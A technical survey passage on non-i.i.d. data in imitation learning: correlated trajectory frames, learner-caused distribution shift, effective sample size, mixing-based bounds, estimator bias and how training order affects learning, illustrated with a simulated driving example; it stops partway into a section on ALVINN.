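# Non-i.i.d. data in learning from human feedback: correlated states, learner-caused distribution shift and dependent corrections

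## What the i.i.d. assumption says and where sequential human feedback breaks it

Most guarantees in machine learning assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same probability distribution and none gives any information about the others. Photographs picked at random from a large archive come close to this. A recording of an hour of driving does not, because each moment depends on the one before. Machines that learn to imitate people learn from recordings of this kind. When a machine trained on the recording starts to drive, its own actions lead to new situations, which may be quite different from the recorded ones. A person sitting beside the machine to correct it speaks up when something looks wrong and otherwise mostly keeps quiet.

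Some of these departures from the assumption only make an estimate noisier, which more data will fix. Others make the estimate wrong on average, and more data of the same kind may only increase confidence in a wrong answer.

### Terms, and twenty drives

A *state* is the situation in which a decision is due, and an *action* is the decision. A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained model, that maps a state (or a history of states) to an action. A *trajectory* is one run of a task from start to end, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person, or another expert such as a planning program, produces for a learner to imitate. A *correction* is anything a person does during or after a run to change the learner's behaviour, and an *intervention* is a correction in which the person takes over the controls.

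Learning from demonstrations is called imitation learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a small neural network from the late 1980s that steered a vehicle from camera images, among the field's earliest successes. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The algorithm fits a policy to pairs of states and expert actions, with the state as the input and the action as the label.

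Suppose a person steers a small vehicle round a course 20 times. Each demonstration lasts 500 frames, and each frame holds a camera image (the state) and the steering angle at that moment (the action), which makes 10,000 state-action pairs in total. The usual next step is to put the pairs in one table, one per row, and give it to an algorithm designed for i.i.d. examples. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, call this "effectively flattening trajectories".

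In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy in a driving simulator on 448 recordings, typically of about 600 frames each. Cutting the recordings into overlapping five-frame windows produced a table of 236,882 rows. Because overlapping windows share frames, the table may contain less information than 236,882 independent examples would.

One more term does most of the work later on. The *state distribution* of a policy is how often each state occurs when that policy is in charge, averaged over the steps of a trajectory. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced the DAgger method, define it as follows. Let d_t(π) be the distribution of the state at step t if policy π has chosen every action up to then. For a task of T steps, the state distribution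 is

d(π) = [d_1(π) + d_2(π) + … + d_T(π)] / T.

Averaging over steps matters because the first frame of every drive shows the starting line and the four-hundredth never does, so frames at different steps have different distributions. This breach of "identically distributed" is harmless, because a row picked at random from the whole table, without regard to its step, has the distribution d(expert).

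The data here are counted by frame rather than by recording. Kieto balanced the recordings between left turns, right turns and going straight on at a junction, but 89% of the windows showed straight driving because most of each 30-second recording covers the drive to and from the junction.

Behaviour cloning minimises the policy's average loss over d(expert), where the loss measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. But anyone who plans to use the policy wants a low average loss over d(learner).

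### The two halves of the assumption

Independence makes the error bar on a policy's average loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of graded frames, n, grows. If we grade a policy's steering on n frames and its loss has standard deviation σ from one frame to another, the variance of the total loss is the sum of the n variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of frames. Independence makes every covariance zero, so the total has variance nσ² and the average has variance σ²/n. The standard error of the average is therefore σ/√n, or σ/100 for 10,000 independent frames.

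Identical distribution determines which population the average error describes, not how wide its error bar is. If the frames the vehicle will meet in use come from the same distribution as the frames in the table, then the error on rows held back from training is an estimate of the error in use. If they don't, adding more rows from the table's distribution won't make it one. For example, a million independent photographs of Norwegian roads give a precise estimate of a policy's error in Norway, but that estimate may be wrong for other countries.

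Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that low error on held-out data implies low error at test time in ordinary supervised learning, but that the two can diverge dramatically in imitation learning. In Kieto's report, the policy's steering differed from the expert's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, over held-out moments of the expert's own drives. Kieto does not count this as evidence that the policy can drive. The policy did drive alone on the simulated road for hours without a collision, though Kieto describes these runs as observed rather than measured. When the data are not identically distributed, a policy with low held-out error may still perform well, but the held-out error no longer guarantees it.

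The literature uses "non-i.i.d." for data that violate either half of the assumption, independence or identical distribution. Ross and colleagues call imitation a "non-i.i.d. supervised learning problem" because the distribution of the inputs depends on the policy itself, which would be true even if every frame were independent of the others. Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, are concerned with independence. They argue that the experiences of robots and animals are correlated because they have bodies and their experiences unfold continuously in space and time. Gawas and colleagues combine the two violations, describing observations that are correlated in time and depend on earlier actions.

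Treating correlated data and distribution shift as separate problems is better practice, and it predates most of these papers. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play video games by trial and error and listed two difficulties: successive states are highly correlated, and the distribution of the data changes as the algorithm learns new behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. In trial-and-error learning the distribution changes throughout training, whereas in behaviour cloning it stays fixed during training and changes abruptly when the learner starts choosing the actions.

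### Correlation alone adds noise, not bias

Correlation by itself does less harm than people often assume, at least to an average. If we choose a policy before looking at the 20 drives, and all the drives have the same length, then the policy's average loss over the 10,000 correlated frames is an unbiased estimate of its average loss on the expert's states.

The proof takes one line. Write L(s) for the policy's loss in state s, m for the number of drives, and s_it for the state at step t of drive i. The average over the table is

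A = (1/mT) Σ_i Σ_t L(s_it).

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent. The term at step t has an expectation equal to that of L under d_t(expert). Averaging these expectations over the T steps gives the expectation of L under d(expert), because d(expert) is defined as the average of the distributions d_t(expert).

The covariances do affect the variance of the average, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the policy steers wrongly in every frame when the sun is low and correctly in every other frame, and each drive has an even chance of a low sun. The true error rate is one half. The average over the table is the share of the 20 drives that had a low sun, and its expectation is also one half, so the estimate is unbiased. But its standard deviation is 0.5/√20, or about 0.11, whereas 10,000 independent frames with the same error rate would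 have given 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005. An error bar computed as if the rows were independent would therefore be about 22 times too narrow.

This is the worst case if the drives are independent of one another. If we pick one frame at random from each drive and discard the rest, the 20 remaining frames are i.i.d. with distribution d(expert). *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) uses this subsampling in a proof to extend a guarantee for independent examples to learning from whole sequences of intermediate steps. The average of the 20 picks has standard deviation σ/√20. Keeping all 500 frames of each drive is equivalent to averaging over all possible picks, and averaging out a random choice never makes an estimate noisier. The 10,000 frames are therefore worth at least 20 independent ones. Their effective sample size is the number of independent frames they are worth, somewhere between 20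 and 10,000.

The drives do have to be independent of each other, though, which is easy to overlook. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of data: independent examples, a single long chain, and many chains that are independent of each other but correlated internally. The 20 drives are of the third kind. So are the training data of large language models and general-purpose robot policies, according to *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). But if the person recorded all 20 drives on one afternoon, the drives share the same sunlight and provide only one observation of lighting conditions.

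The other two conditions also matter. A policy fitted to these same frames will have a misleadingly low loss on them, which is ordinary overfitting and happens with i.i.d. data too. Equal length matters because a flat table gives long runs more weight. Suppose half the runs last 500 frames with an average loss of 0.1, and the other half end in a ditch after 100 frames with an average loss of 0.5. The average loss is 0.3 over runs but 0.17 over rows. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and flattening the runs gives the average over rows without anyone having chosen it.

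### Where bias gets in

The unbiased estimate is an estimate of loss *on the expert's states*. Most of the trouble starts there.

The learner's own actions change which states come next. A slightly wrong turn puts the vehicle a little off the line, where the expert never drove and the table therefore has no rows, and further errors may follow. Ross and colleagues observed this in a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. They trained a steering policy only on a human expert's laps, and adding laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap. They explain that most of the laps were very similar and did not help the policy learn how to recover from its own mistakes. More laps would have narrowed the error bar on the policy's loss over d(expert) without reducing the falls.

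A policy can also learn to rely on the previous action. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that should stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who braked a moment ago is nearly always braking now, so repeating the previous action predicts the expert's action very well. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another and the car keeps braking. Here too the input distribution differs between the recordings and the road, but the input that shifts is the policy's own previous action.

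Corrections are a selected sample, because a frame is included only when a person judges that something in it needs correcting. A vehicle that rarely drifts may therefore produce a table of corrections that is almost entirely drift, and averages over that table cover only the moments when people chose to act. What a person does at one moment also affects whether there is anything to correct at the next.

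One case seems to contradict the argument of the last section. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study experts whose actions carry noise that lasts for several steps, and find that this noise creates spurious correlations between states and actions. If a steering stick jams to the left for ten frames, the vehicle moves left, and the table now has rows in which a vehicle left of the centre line is paired with steering to the left. A learner will pick up this association, although the expert meant to steer right. Noise drawn independently in every frame would not create it, because the error that moved the vehicle would be unrelated to the error in the present action. The average loss is still an unbiased estimate of disagreement with the *recorded* actions, but those actions are no longer a fair guide to what the expert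 intended.

Finally, the argument about expectations does not apply to some estimators that are not plain averages, the most common being the sample variance. If the frames in a series have the same mean and variance σ², and the average correlation over all pairs of frames is r, then the usual formula has an expected value of σ²(1 − r). When r is 0.9, that is a tenth of the true variance. In the low-sun case, every frame of a drive has the same loss, so the variance estimated from one drive is exactly zero. An error bar computed from a single short drive is therefore too narrow, both because the estimated spread is too small and because the count of independent frames is too large.

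The last column of the table below takes "more data of the same kind" to mean further recordings made in the same way.

| Failure | Half of the assumption that breaks | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames resemble each other | Independence | Yes, if it means more separate drives; extra frames from the same drives add less |
| The learner's actions lead to states that the expert did not visit | Identical distribution | Little, while the expert keeps to the same states |
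| The policy leans on the previous action | Identical distribution | Not reliably; the data must include moments when repeating the last action is wrong |
| People choose when to correct | Both: the corrected moments are a selection, and one correction affects the next | No, not against the selection; it describes the same selected moments more precisely |
| Noise in the expert's actions lasts several steps | Independence, between the noise and the state | No |
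| The estimator is biased in short series | Independence | Longer series usually help; averaging the results of many short ones does not |

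## How much information a correlated trajectory carries

The 20 drives of 500 frames carry as much information as somewhere between 20 and 10,000 independent frames, which is too wide a range to plan with. The equivalent number depends on how quickly the correlation between frames fades and on the quantity being estimated. The same 10,000 frames can be equivalent to a few hundred independent frames for estimating one quantity and to nearly 10,000 for estimating another.

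### The variance of a correlated average

Take a series of n frames in which the loss has variance σ² at every frame, and let ρ_k be the correlation between the losses of two frames k steps apart. The variance of the total loss is again the sum of the n variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. There are n − k pairs of frames at distance k, each with covariance σ²ρ_k, so dividing by n² gives

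Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/n) ρ_k], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

For independent frames the bracket equals 1. In general, the effective sample size is n divided by the bracket.

Correlation often decays geometrically, so that ρ_k = r^k for some r between 0 and 1. If the series is long compared with the time this takes to fade, then 1 − k/n is close to 1 in every term that matters. The sum r + r² + r³ + … equals r/(1 − r), the bracket becomes (1 + r)/(1 − r), and

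effective sample size ≈ n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

Suppose trees line part of the course, the vehicle switches between sun and shade with probability 0.025 per frame, and the policy steers correctly in sun and wrongly in shade. The losses of frames k steps apart then have correlation 0.95^k. A 500-frame drive gives as much information about the error rate as 500 × 0.05/1.95, or about 13, independent frames, and all 20 drives give as much as about 256. (Keeping the 1 − k/n terms raises the total to 267.) The true error rate is one half, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. Treating all 10,000 frames as independent would give a standard error of 0.005.

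The r in this formula is the correlation between the losses, not between the images. Two neighbouring images can be almost identical while their losses are nearly uncorrelated, for instance if most of the loss comes from tremor in the expert's hand. The effective sample size of a dataset therefore depends on which quantity is averaged over it.

Some correlation does not fade, because all the frames of one drive share a driver, a camera mount and a day's weather. If every pair of frames within a drive has the same correlation c, the bracket becomes 1 + (T − 1)c, where T is the number of frames in the drive. Survey statisticians call this the *design effect*, which arises when they interview whole households or schools instead of scattered individuals. With c = 0.1 and T = 500, it is 50.9, so the 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. The low-sun case of the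 previous section had c = 1, which gives a design effect of 500 and the equivalent of 20 independent frames.

A constant correlation of 0.1 between frames in the same drive leaves less information here than a correlation that fades as 0.95^k between frames k steps apart, and the gap widens with longer drives. Doubling every drive to 1,000 frames would double the effective sample size under fading correlation to about 513 independent frames, but would raise it only from 196 to 198 under constant correlation. With a constant correlation c, longer drives can't raise it above m/c, which is 200 for m = 20 drives and c = 0.1. Recording 20 more drives would double both figures. Real recordings probably contain both kinds of correlation. If a tenth of the variance is constant within a drive and the rest fades as 0.95^k, the original 20 drives are worth about 119 independent frames.

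### Mixing times and blocks

These formulas apply to the average loss of one policy chosen before looking at the data. A learning algorithm compares many policies on the same data, so its guarantee must cover all of them at once, including those whose r nobody has measured. Theorists therefore measure the dependence of the whole process.

A standard measure of dependence is the β-mixing coefficient, β(k), which *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) defines in the usual way. For each possible past, find the event k or more steps ahead whose probability changes most when that past is known. β(k) is the size of this change, averaged over the possible pasts. The *mixing time* is the number of steps after which β(k) falls below a chosen tolerance, often 1/4. In the shade example, knowing that the vehicle is in shade now moves the probability of shade k frames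 later away from one half by ½ × 0.95^k, which first falls below 1/4 at 14 frames.

The shade example is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state. For such chains, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty* bounds β(k) by a constant times |λ₂|^k, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1. In the shade example, λ₂ is 0.95.

Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, extended theorems about independent data to sequences whose dependence fades as observations get further apart. Her method couples the dependent sequence with independent blocks. It works as follows for one continuous drive of 10,000 frames through the same sun and shade.

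1. Cut the drive into 66 consecutive blocks of 150 frames and discard the last 100 frames.
2. Set the even-numbered blocks aside. This leaves 33 odd-numbered blocks with a gap of 150 frames between each and the next.
3. Replace these 33 blocks with imaginary ones that have the same distribution inside each block but are independent of each other. The replacement changes the probability of any event by at most 32 × β(150), one β for each gap. Since β(150) is about 0.00023, the total change is below 0.01.
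4. Apply an ordinary theorem for independent examples to the 33 imaginary blocks, with the average loss in a block as one example. Add the change from step 3 to the theorem's probability of failure.
5. Do the same with the even-numbered blocks. If the bound holds for both halves, it holds for the whole.

The argument holds for any dependence inside a block, provided the blocks are long enough that the number of gaps times β(block length) is small. When β decays geometrically, the required length grows like the mixing time times log n. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore treats the number of effective blocks as the sample size.

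The 33 blocks are far fewer than the 256 independent frames that the variance formula gives for the same drive. The count is lower because the guarantee covers every policy and does not require measuring r. Yu's results also cover dependence that decays more slowly than geometrically. If the coefficients decay slightly faster than k^(−s), the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−s/(1+s)). This rate is n^(−1/2) at s = 1 and slows to n^(−1/3) at s = ½.

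Halgryn and colleagues applied a related notion of mixing to deep Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that fits a neural network to stored transitions. In their bounds, dependence worsens the exponent of the rate of learning, not only its constant factor. These are upper bounds that a better proof might improve, so they do not prove that dependence slows learning.

Sometimes no proof can remove the limit that correlation places on learning. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) constructs two models that no estimator can reliably distinguish using a short trajectory, because a slowly mixing process may never enter the region where the models differ. If a vehicle circles the northern half of a course for an hour before crossing to the southern half, a recording of that hour may contain no information about the southern half, however many frames it has.

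### Three sample sizes for the same drives

Each separate drive restarts the process, so the data will eventually include the southern half if some drives start there. Shekhtman and colleagues compare three theoretical effective sample sizes for m independent trajectories of length T.

The smallest sample size is m, the number of trajectories. It treats each whole trajectory as one example and requires no assumption about what happens inside a trajectory. Some guarantees for behaviour cloning also count trajectories, for reasons related to the learner's effect on the states it visits.

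The next effective sample size is mT/κ, where κ is the mixing time multiplied by a logarithmic factor. It comes from laying the trajectories end to end and applying the blocking argument to the resulting series. Dependence stops at every join, so κ never has to exceed T, and a process that does not mix still has a sample size of order m. For the shade example, with a 5% chance of failure, κ is about 225 frames and mT/κ is about 44.

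The largest possible effective sample size is mT, which counts all 10,000 frames. Shekhtman and colleagues prove that this size is attainable, up to logarithmic factors, for recovering the parameters of a correctly specified model.

The 10,000 frames counted as only 256 independent frames for estimating an average, but they can count as 10,000 here because the question is different. Suppose someone wants to know how often the vehicle crosses between sun and shade, rather than how much of the time it spends in shade. At each step it crosses with probability 0.025, whatever happened before, so the crossings are independent even though the frames are strongly correlated. Twenty drives contain 9,980 such steps, and the estimated crossing rate has a standard deviation of about 0.0016. The share of time in shade, estimated from the same frames, has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

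Fisher information makes the point general. It measures how sharply, on average, the log-probability of the data curves around the true parameter. A sharper curve allows a more precise estimate. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a trajectory z_1, …, z_T is a sum over steps:

log p(z_1, …, z_T) = Σ_t log p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}).

The log-likelihood of a trajectory is a sum with one term per step, each conditional on the steps before it, whether or not the steps are independent. The Fisher information is minus the expected second derivative of this sum, so it is the sum of the contributions from each step. The covariances that inflated the variance of the average loss disappear here, because the first derivative of each term, taken at the true parameter, has mean zero given everything before it. For a two-state chain that stays put with probability θ, each of the T −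 1 transitions contributes 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and the information in one trajectory is (T − 1)/[θ(1 − θ)].

Classical theory then gives a squared error of order 1/(mT) as the number of trajectories goes to infinity. Shekhtman and colleagues want a result for a finite number of trajectories, and their argument has two steps.

They begin by treating each trajectory as a single example, as in the most cautious approach, and fitting the model by maximum likelihood. A classical type of result then bounds the distance between the fitted and the true distribution of *whole trajectories*. The distance is the Hellinger distance, whose square is

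d²(p, q) = ∫ (√p − √q)².

For a model with a fixed number of parameters, this squared distance is at most of order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not yet shrink as the trajectory length T grows.

The second step converts a distance between distributions into a distance between parameters. Near the true parameter θ*, the squared Hellinger distance is approximately

d² ≈ ¼ × I_T × (θ̂ − θ*)²,

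where θ̂ is the estimate and I_T is the Fisher information of a whole trajectory. If I_T grows in proportion to T, then T(θ̂ − θ*)² is at most of order 1/m, and the squared error is at most of order 1/(mT). A small change in the crossing rate barely alters the distribution of one step, but it alters the distribution of 500 steps a great deal. Two models that nearly agree on whole trajectories must therefore have parameters that agree very closely.

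The approximation holds only near θ*, so there must be enough trajectories for the first step to bring the estimate into that neighbourhood. This step is the "localization" in *Hellinger localization*, the method's name. The model family must contain the true process, different parameters must produce distinguishable trajectories, and the Fisher information must grow with T. The derivatives of the log-likelihood also cannot be too large, but the process does not have to mix.

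The required number of trajectories, m, can be large. If the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, m only has to grow like a power of log T. Otherwise m has to exceed roughly T, although Shekhtman and colleagues believe this comes from their method of proof rather than the problem itself. Twenty drives of 500 frames would not meet that condition. Even in the concave two-state case, the general method requires m of order 1/[θ(1 − θ)]². With θ = 0.975 that is about 1,700 drives before constants and logarithms, whereas an elementary argument requires only mT of order 41. The theorem shows that the full count is attainable, but it is a poor guide to how many drives to record.

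### When dependence costs little, and when it costs nearly everything

Predicting a steering angle from image features is closer to imitation than counting shadows is. Tu and colleagues analysed the linear version of this problem, with d features and m trajectories of T steps each. When m is at least of order d, the worst-case error is of order d/(mT), the same as for mT independent examples. With fewer trajectories, it is at least of order d²/(m²T), which is d/m times larger. For 100 features and 20 drives, d/m is five.

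The frames count in full only if three conditions hold. First, the expert's steering must be a linear function of the features, apart from noise. If the true relation is curved, a straight line will err in the same direction on neighbouring frames, and those errors are correlated in the way that reduced 10,000 frames to 256. Second, the noise in each action must have mean zero given everything before it, unlike the noise from the jammed steering stick in the previous section. Third, the states must vary. Five hundred frames of straight road average out the tremor in the driver's hand very well, but they don't show how the driver handles bends.

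Mechanical systems without noise show why variety matters. Hu, Martín de Diego and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods*, reconstruct a system's energy function from recorded motion. The starting state and the laws of motion determine the whole trajectory, so all the randomness lies in the starting states. The system also conserves energy, so a longer recording never reaches a state with a different energy. Hu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the number of trajectories but not with their length. Longer trajectories may still help, since a sharper bound might shrink with length too.

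Dependence is most expensive when something unobserved stays constant throughout a trajectory. Suppose someone knocks the camera mount between drives, so that each drive has its own constant steering offset with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every frame adds fresh noise with the same standard deviation. The estimate of the average offset has variance

0.1²/20 + 0.1²/10,000 = 0.0005 + 0.000001.

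Making each drive longer would shrink only the second term. In the design effect formula, c is one half, and the 10,000 frames carry as much information as 40 independent frames.

Some quantities can still be estimated well when a hidden constant affects the whole trajectory. Shekhtman and colleagues study trajectories in which an unseen coin toss at the start selects one of two Markov chains. The influence of the toss never fades, so the process does not mix by the usual definitions. From m trajectories of length T, they recover the parameters of both chains with a squared error of order 1/(mT), up to logarithms, because a long trajectory reveals which chain produced it. Their theorem assumes the coin is known to be fair. Someone estimating the coin's bias from 20 trajectories would have at most 20 tosses to learn from, however long the trajectories were.

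### Estimates that short series bias

In all these cases, dependence changes the precision of an estimate. If we are estimating the correlation itself, dependence can also bias the result.

Regressing each value in a series on the value before it, with an intercept, gives an estimate of r that is too low on average, even if the model is correct and the noise is independent at each step. Maurice Kendall's approximation for the bias is −(1 + 3r)/n. With r = 0.9 and n = 50, the bias is about −0.07, so the average estimate is about 0.83.

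Part of this, −(1 + r)/n, comes from estimating the mean. A short series that wanders upwards has a high average, so the series appears, relative to that average, to return to its centre faster than it does. The remaining −2r/n arises because the estimated slope is a ratio of two random sums, and the expectation of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expectations.

This bias makes a short series seem to contain more information than it does. Fifty frames with r = 0.9 are worth about 2.6 independent ones, but putting the biased estimate of 0.83 into the formula gives about 4.6.

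Pooling many series removes the part of the bias that comes from the ratio, since sums over many series are nearly constant. If all series share one intercept, pooling also removes the rest of the bias, because it estimates that intercept ever more precisely. If each series has its own intercept, as in a model with a separate offset for every driver, each new series adds a mean to estimate from only T frames, so the rest of the bias remains however many trajectories are pooled. Economists call this *Nickell bias*, after Stephen Nickell.

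A short calculation shows why. Let the fresh noise have variance s². Subtracting each series' own mean is what fitting separate intercepts amounts to. The mean of a long series is roughly the mean of its noise divided by 1 − r, so after the subtraction the previous value and the new noise are slightly negatively related. Summed over a series, their products have an expectation of about −s²/(1 − r) instead of zero. The squared deviations of the series sum to about Ts²/(1 − r²). The bias of the slope is the first quantity divided by the second:

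−[s²/(1 − r)] / [Ts²/(1 − r²)] = −(1 + r)/T.

Adding trajectories multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same number, so m cancels. With r = 0.9 and T = 50, the bias in the estimate of r is about −0.04, whether there are 20 trajectories or 20 million. For drives of 500 frames with r = 0.95, it is −0.004, which hardly matters. Fitting one shared intercept instead is risky, because if the drivers differ, their constant differences look like persistence over time and the estimate of r comes out too high.

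### Dropping frames

A common response to correlated frames is to keep only every k-th one, which makes the remaining frames less correlated. If neighbouring frames had correlation r, neighbouring kept frames have correlation r^k. Halgryn and colleagues prove more broadly that if a sampler draws from a store of past transitions in order and without repeats, the dependence between samples decays at least as fast as in the original series.

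But there are also fewer rows. For the shade example, the geometric formula gives the following figures for all 20 drives together.

| Keep every | Frames kept | Correlation of neighbouring kept frames | Effective sample size for the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| frame | 10,000 | 0.95 | 256 |
| 10th frame | 1,000 | 0.60 | 251 |
| 25th frame | 400 | 0.28 | 226 |
| 50th frame | 200 | 0.08 | 171 |
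| 100th frame | 100 | 0.01 | 99 |

The last column never rises, even without geometric decay. As with the single random frame per drive in the previous section, the average over all frames is the average of the possible thinned averages, so it cannot be noisier than they typically are. More generally, any calculation that can be done with the thinned set can also be done with all the frames.

Thinning is still useful. Keeping every tenth frame cuts storage by nine tenths and loses only 2% of the information about the average loss. Thinning also makes error bars less misleading when they are computed as if the rows were independent. Keeping every fiftieth frame leaves 200 rows, which carry as much information about the average loss as 171 independent rows, so treating them as independent overstates the sample size only slightly.

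The loss can be much larger when estimating other quantities. Keeping every tenth frame retains only about 60% of the information about the crossing rate, because if a vehicle enters and leaves the shade between two kept frames, those frames don't record the crossings. In a regression like those Tu and colleagues studied, with fresh noise and many drives, all mT frames contribute information, so keeping a tenth of them retains a tenth of the information.

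In *TSD*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) choose frames by their content, looking for the parts of a robot demonstration that decide whether the task succeeds. Their detector marks a segment as precise where the paths of different demonstrations lie close together, and as agile where the robot turns at speed. They trained policies on a fifth of the data in full plus the marked segments of further demonstrations, and compared them with policies trained on randomly chosen whole demonstrations with a similar total number of frames. In the smaller of two such comparisons, the success rate on a simulated task called Transport was 69.5% with marked segments and 49.5% with random demonstrations. On another task, Tool Hang, it was 35.7% with both.

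Some of the marked segments' advantage may come from the number of demonstrations they are drawn from rather than from their content. For the same number of frames, they come from more demonstrations than the random selection does, and more demonstrations are valuable in themselves. Comparing them with random segments from the same demonstrations would separate the two effects.

In the larger comparison, the selected Transport data contained 84% of the frames and gave 95.3% success, against 89.3% for the full dataset. Removing frames cannot have added information. If the difference is not due to chance, a likely explanation is that behaviour cloning minimises an average over rows, so deleting uneventful movement gives the difficult moments more weight. Weighting the rows from those moments more heavily might have the same effect without deleting anything.

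Neighbouring frames in a Markov chain can be strongly correlated. In the shade example, which is a Markov chain, their correlation is 0.95. The Markov property therefore does not make each transition "locally independent", though Zhao and colleagues use that claim to justify breaking up trajectories. Choosing frames by their *state* is safe because the expert's choice of action in a given state stays the same whichever states are kept. Choosing frames by the *action* is riskier. Suppose half the demonstrators swerve round an obstacle and the other half stop in front of it. A rule that keeps fast turns would keep mostly the swerves, and the policy would learn that experts nearly always swerve.

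Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, select whole demonstrations by quality. They rank demonstrations by the total power in the frequency spectrum of the robot's path, reasoning that jerky movement adds power at high frequencies. On one benchmark task they discarded the worse-ranked half, and the remaining demonstrations had an average quality label of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.99 for a random half.

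The reasoning has a gap, because shuffling the frames of a demonstration would leave its score unchanged. By Parseval's theorem, power summed over all frequencies depends only on the squared positions and the number of frames. As defined, the score also penalises long demonstrations, which may explain some of its success. Discarding half the demonstrations also halves m, the effective sample size for anything that stays constant within a demonstration.

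## Training order, data splits and error bars when examples come in trajectories

The effective sample size limits what a developer can learn from the 20 drives. The order in which the training program reads the frames affects how close the developer gets to that limit. To tell how good the result is, the developer also needs to choose the right frames to hold back for testing and compute the error bar correctly.

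### Reading a drive in order

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the parameters θ slightly after each small batch of examples. The update is θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the batch's loss and η is the step size. Take a model with one parameter, which predicts the same steering angle θ in every frame, and update it after every frame. If the recorded angle is y and the loss is ½(y − θ)², the update becomes

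θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηy.

The model is a weighted average of the angles so far, and the frame k steps back has weight η(1 − η)^k.

Suppose a drive starts with 300 frames of a bend at a steering angle of 1 and ends with 200 frames of straight road at an angle of 0. The best constant prediction is the average, 0.6. If the program starts from θ = 0 with η = 0.02 and reads the frames in order, θ is 0.998 at the end of the bend and 0.02 at the end of the drive. If it reads the same frames in random order, θ ends near 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The latest frames still affect θ most, but they are now a random sample of the whole drive.

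A real network sees the image, so it can steer differently on bends and on straights. Training on the straight then harms the bend only if the two gradients conflict. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) gives a first-order approximation for this. For a small step that reduces the loss on the straight,

R_bend(θ − η∇R_straight) ≈ R_bend(θ) − η⟨∇R_bend, ∇R_straight⟩,

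where R is the average loss on each stretch and the angle brackets are the inner product. If the inner product is positive, the step improves both stretches. If it is negative, the step makes the bend worse, and a long straight repeats that step hundreds of times. In the paper's experiments, gradients conflicted when the stream switched between pairs of digits or groups of airlines, but tended not to when the data were ordered only by time. Reading in order therefore does not always cause forgetting.

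Carreira, King and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, trained networks on long video streams without shuffling. Consecutive gradients pointed in very similar directions, whereas with shuffled video their cosine similarity was centred near zero. Optimisers with momentum, which follow a running average of past gradients, did worse on the streams than optimisers without it, probably because averaging cancels noise only when the gradients are fairly independent. When they are nearly parallel, the average mainly keeps updates going in the old direction after the scene has changed.

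In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) compared training on shuffled and sequential video clips. They trained a network to reconstruct hidden parts of the clips, then tested how well a small classifier could recognise actions from the network's features. On one dataset, accuracy was 54.9% with shuffled clips, and 46.1% and 30.3% with two sequential arrangements.

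The two sequential runs are the cleaner comparison because they used the same clips, four from each video, in batches of 512. The run that reached 46.1% accuracy put a video's four clips in the same batch, so the next batch came from other videos. The run that reached 30.3% put the first clips of 512 videos in one batch and the second clips of the same videos in the next. Similarity between successive batches therefore reduced accuracy more than similarity within a batch did. On a second dataset, the three accuracies were much closer, at 46.3%, 44.7% and 43.5%.

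Han and colleagues also tried removing from each gradient its component along the running average of earlier gradients. This raised the two results from 46.1% to 48.0% and from 30.3% to 32.6%, a small part of the gain from shuffling. It helped far more when they took a network trained on shuffled photographs and continued training it on a single walk through Venice. The network's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell from 74.4% to 1.8% with the ordinary optimiser, but only to 51.8% with the modified one.

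Some developers want recent data to count most. *cPNN* (2026), which describes a method for data streams that change over time, feeds in examples chronologically and acknowledges that this minimises the loss on the latest data rather than on all of it. This makes sense if upcoming data will resemble the latest data, but less sense for a policy that has to handle the whole course.

### ALVINN's buffer of road images

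Live training on human driving has always carried a risk of forgetting. ALVINN, the steering network mentioned at the start, originally learned from 1,200 synthetic road images. Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, replaced these with "training on-the-fly", in which the network learned from the current camera image and the person's current steering direction as the person drove.

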